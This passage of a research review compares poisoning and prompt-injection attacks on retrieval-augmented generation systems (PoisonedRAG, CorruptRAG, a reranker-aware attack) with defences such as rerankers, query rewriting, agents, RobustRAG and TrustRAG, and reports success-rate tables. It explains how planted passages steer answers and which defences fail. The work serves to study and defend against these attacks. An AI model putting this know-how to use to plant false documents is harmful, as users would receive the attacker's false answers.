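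The table gives ASRs with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. The last two rows are for a new attack that Yang and colleagues designed for systems that use rerankers. Its white-box version uses the reranker's parameters.

| Attack | No reranker | Reranker | Reranker and reworded queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages without a copied question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 24.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
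| CorruptRAG, fluent | 85.0% | 27.2% | 24.4% |
| New attack, black-box | 91.8% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| New attack, white-box | 82.2% | 72.2% | 63.8% |

The reranker more than halved the success rate of PoisonedRAG and cut CorruptRAG's by two thirds. Rewording often failed to weaken the basic version of CorruptRAG in the 2025 benchmark, but the reranker lowered that version's success rate from 85.8% to 3.0%. Also rewording the queries reduced success rates by only another three to ten percentage points.

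Most of the reranker's benefit seems to come from cancelling the advantage of a copied question. PoisonedRAG did 36 points better than false passages that lacked the copy when there was no reranker, but only 7 points better when there was one. Yang and colleagues credit the reranker's closer reading, which lets it detect that a question fits poorly in front of a passage. However, they also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so the attacker's copy no longer distinguished a document from the others. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes, so an operator who installs a reranker without that extra step may get less protection.

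An attacker who knows about the reranker can regain some of the lost success. With only one planted text per question, the white-box version of the new attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions. The attack also transferred between rerankers. On HotpotQA, texts tuned for MiniLM succeeded 72.8% of the time against MiniLM and 65.8% of the time against a system that used a different reranker, ELECTRA. Rerankers are still useful, but older attacks had low success rates against them partly because nobody had designed those attacks to face a reranker.

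### Systems that write their own searches

In some newer systems, a language model decides what to search for, and the user's own words may never reach the retriever. If exact wording mattered greatly, these systems should resist poisoning without added defences. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes several of them, using planted texts built for the original questions. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

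| System | How it searches | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Once, with the user's question | 62% | 88% |
| RQ-RAG | With smaller, clearer questions made from the original | 70% | 73% |
| IRCoT | Again with its own draft, if the draft lacks an answer | 60% | 87% |
| FLARE | Only if the model is unsure of its first answer | 11% | 12% |

RQ-RAG changes the query most. PoisonedRAG does better against it than against ordinary RAG, while CorruptRAG does worse. FLARE gives strong protection, but the researchers attribute this to its skipping the search when the model is confident. Skipping the search avoids poisoned documents but also gives up any useful information in the corpus. FLARE's accuracy under these attacks was about 65%, compared with 82% for ordinary RAG when not under attack.

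Rewriting queries could even help an attacker. People phrase the same question in many ways, but a language model that rewrites their queries may turn them all into nearly the same sentence, which an attacker could predict by running a similar model. None of these experiments tests this.

#### Questions that depend on a conversation

The benchmark's multi-turn test changed the wording more drastically. A language model turned each target question into a five-turn conversation. The early turns named the people or things involved, and the last turn asked the target question with pronouns and a different sentence structure. The system then rewrote that last turn as a standalone question and searched with it.

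| Attack on Natural Questions | Planted share of top five, single question → conversation | ASR, single question → conversation |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% → 65% | 62% → 44% |
| CorruptRAG, basic | 86% → 49% | 89% → 34% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent | 95% → 64% | 88% → 48% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 91% → 52% | 94% → 17% |

The planted share fell by about a third or more, a much larger drop than in PoisonedRAG's ordinary paraphrase tests. The researchers attribute the drop to the rewriting, which is a reasonable explanation for retrieval. The result suggests that paraphrase tests with tidy, complete questions understate how much real users' wording can weaken an attack.

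Another likely cause of the fall in ASR is the earlier conversation, which may have given the answering model good evidence before it searched. The model that wrote each conversation knew the correct answer, and the earlier turns contained helpful replies from the assistant. The prompt injection results support this explanation, since the attack's texts still filled half of the top five but rarely changed the answer. Earlier dialogue had a similar effect in the AuthChain experiments.

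A lower attack success rate here didn't always mean that users got the right answer. With GPT-4.1 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 26% of the PoisonedRAG questions and the correct answer to only 38%. The rest got a different wrong answer or none.

#### Agents

An agent is a language model that can search repeatedly and decide when it has enough evidence. When Zou and colleagues tried PoisonedRAG on an agent, it succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from their three collections, well below its results with ordinary RAG. But an agent differs from ordinary RAG in more than its search terms, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from wording.

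*Architecture Matters* compares four designs under the same attack, which plants one document per question. It uses 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-5 mini as the language model in every design. The ordinary system reads the ten best passages. The agent starts with ten and can search again. In the debate system, ten copies of the model read one passage each and argue about the answer. The recursive system takes in whole Wikipedia articles on the topic, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to search and compare them.

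The table covers only questions that the system answered correctly without the planted document and for which it retrieved that document once it was added. The plain false passage contains neither a copy of the question nor an attack on other sources.

| Design | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG (fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
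| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agent was about half as likely as ordinary RAG to repeat CorruptRAG's false claim, even though all four designs retrieved the CorruptRAG text almost every time. The agent's retrieval count covers only its first search, for which it may have used the user's question unchanged. The plain false passage is a better test because it had no copied question to help it. The agent's first search found that passage about as often as ordinary RAG did, roughly 61% of the time. If the agent did reword the question, the rewording made little difference to retrieval.

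The agent's resistance must therefore come mostly from what it did next. It could look for corroboration, and its later searches may have retrieved genuine passages that outweighed the planted one. The wording of those searches may also have no longer matched the planted document. The study doesn't report what they retrieved, so it can't isolate the effect of rewriting. An experiment could do that by fixing the number of searches and comparing the results when the agent uses the user's words with the results when it uses its own.

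The recursive system's low rate has even less to do with wording. Because it covers so much text, it read the plain false passage about 94% of the time, far more often than the others. Its advantage may come from the amount of genuine text it reads, its way of comparing passages, or both. It's also slow, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for ordinary RAG.

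### Comparing the retrieved documents

Other defences try to limit the damage after a poisoned document is retrieved, so they should work equally well however the user words the question. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately, then builds the final answer from keywords that recur across those answers. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by similarity, removes suspicious ones, and has the model answer from the rest together with its own knowledge. The benchmark compares these defences with rewording on Natural Questions, where the system answered 82% of questions correctly without an attack or a defence.

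| Defence | PoisonedRAG (black-box): ASR | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | CorruptRAG (fluent): ASR | CorruptRAG: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Reworded queries | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

TrustRAG's apparent lead over the other defenses comes partly from discarding the retrieved evidence. The researchers found from its logs that it often removed all five retrieved texts, even when every one was genuine. On the version of HotpotQA with 30 extra correct texts per question, it removed at least 94% of the genuine texts under every attack. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on that version, the system answered 88% of questions correctly without a defense and 59% with TrustRAG.

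With no texts left, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. That is acceptable for well-known facts, but not for questions about a company's private files or a treatment guideline that changed last month, which RAG systems are usually built to answer.

RobustRAG depends on having enough genuine texts to compare. In the medium expansion of Natural Questions, where CorruptRAG texts filled about two of the five places, RobustRAG lowered the ASR from 50% to 8%. In the MS MARCO equivalent, where they filled about three and a half, the ASR fell only from 66% to 40%. An attacker who can plant several documents per question therefore weakens this defence considerably.

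Both defences did worse against the new attack by Yang and colleagues, in a system that already had a reranker. RobustRAG lowered the white-box version's ASR only from 72.2% to 69.2%, and TrustRAG lowered it to 48.0%. Both also slowed the system, which took 3.4 minutes to answer 100 questions without either defence, 16.8 with TrustRAG and 25.3 with RobustRAG.

The debate system in *Architecture Matters* also compares documents, and it has a similar problem with usefulness. CorruptRAG succeeded against it about as often as a plain false passage did, so the debate seems to have neutralised CorruptRAG's persuasive framing. But even with a clean corpus, the system gave no definite answer to 41% of questions. The study's version differs from the original design and may perform worse.

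Simpler filters check each document by itself, and they have little to detect in fluent false passages. The benchmark tested one filter that flags unnatural text and another that flags unusually long embeddings. On Natural Questions, neither changed the ASR of PoisonedRAG or CorruptRAG by more than two percentage points. The unnatural-text filter did better against some attacks on MS MARCO, where it lowered the ASR of the basic version of CorruptRAG from 76% to 56%.

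### Protecting a list of expected questions

Xian and colleagues propose a detector for their medical attack that uses distances between embeddings. The detector doesn't depend on a later user's exact words, but the defender must first supply a set of queries to protect. The defender, much like the attacker, therefore has to predict what doctors will ask. Questions about individual patients would be harder to list than common treatment questions, which are easy to write down.

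The same is true of adding correct documents to the corpus. In the benchmark, 30 extra correct texts per question lowered the ASR on Natural Questions from 62% to 3% for PoisonedRAG and from 88% to 20% for the fluent version of CorruptRAG. Rewording never reduced the ASR of either attack by as much, and the system still answered most questions correctly. But the researchers wrote those texts for the questions under attack and began each with a copy of the question. To get the same benefit, an operator would have to know which questions need protecting. Operators can at least consult their own records of past queries, which most attackers can't see.
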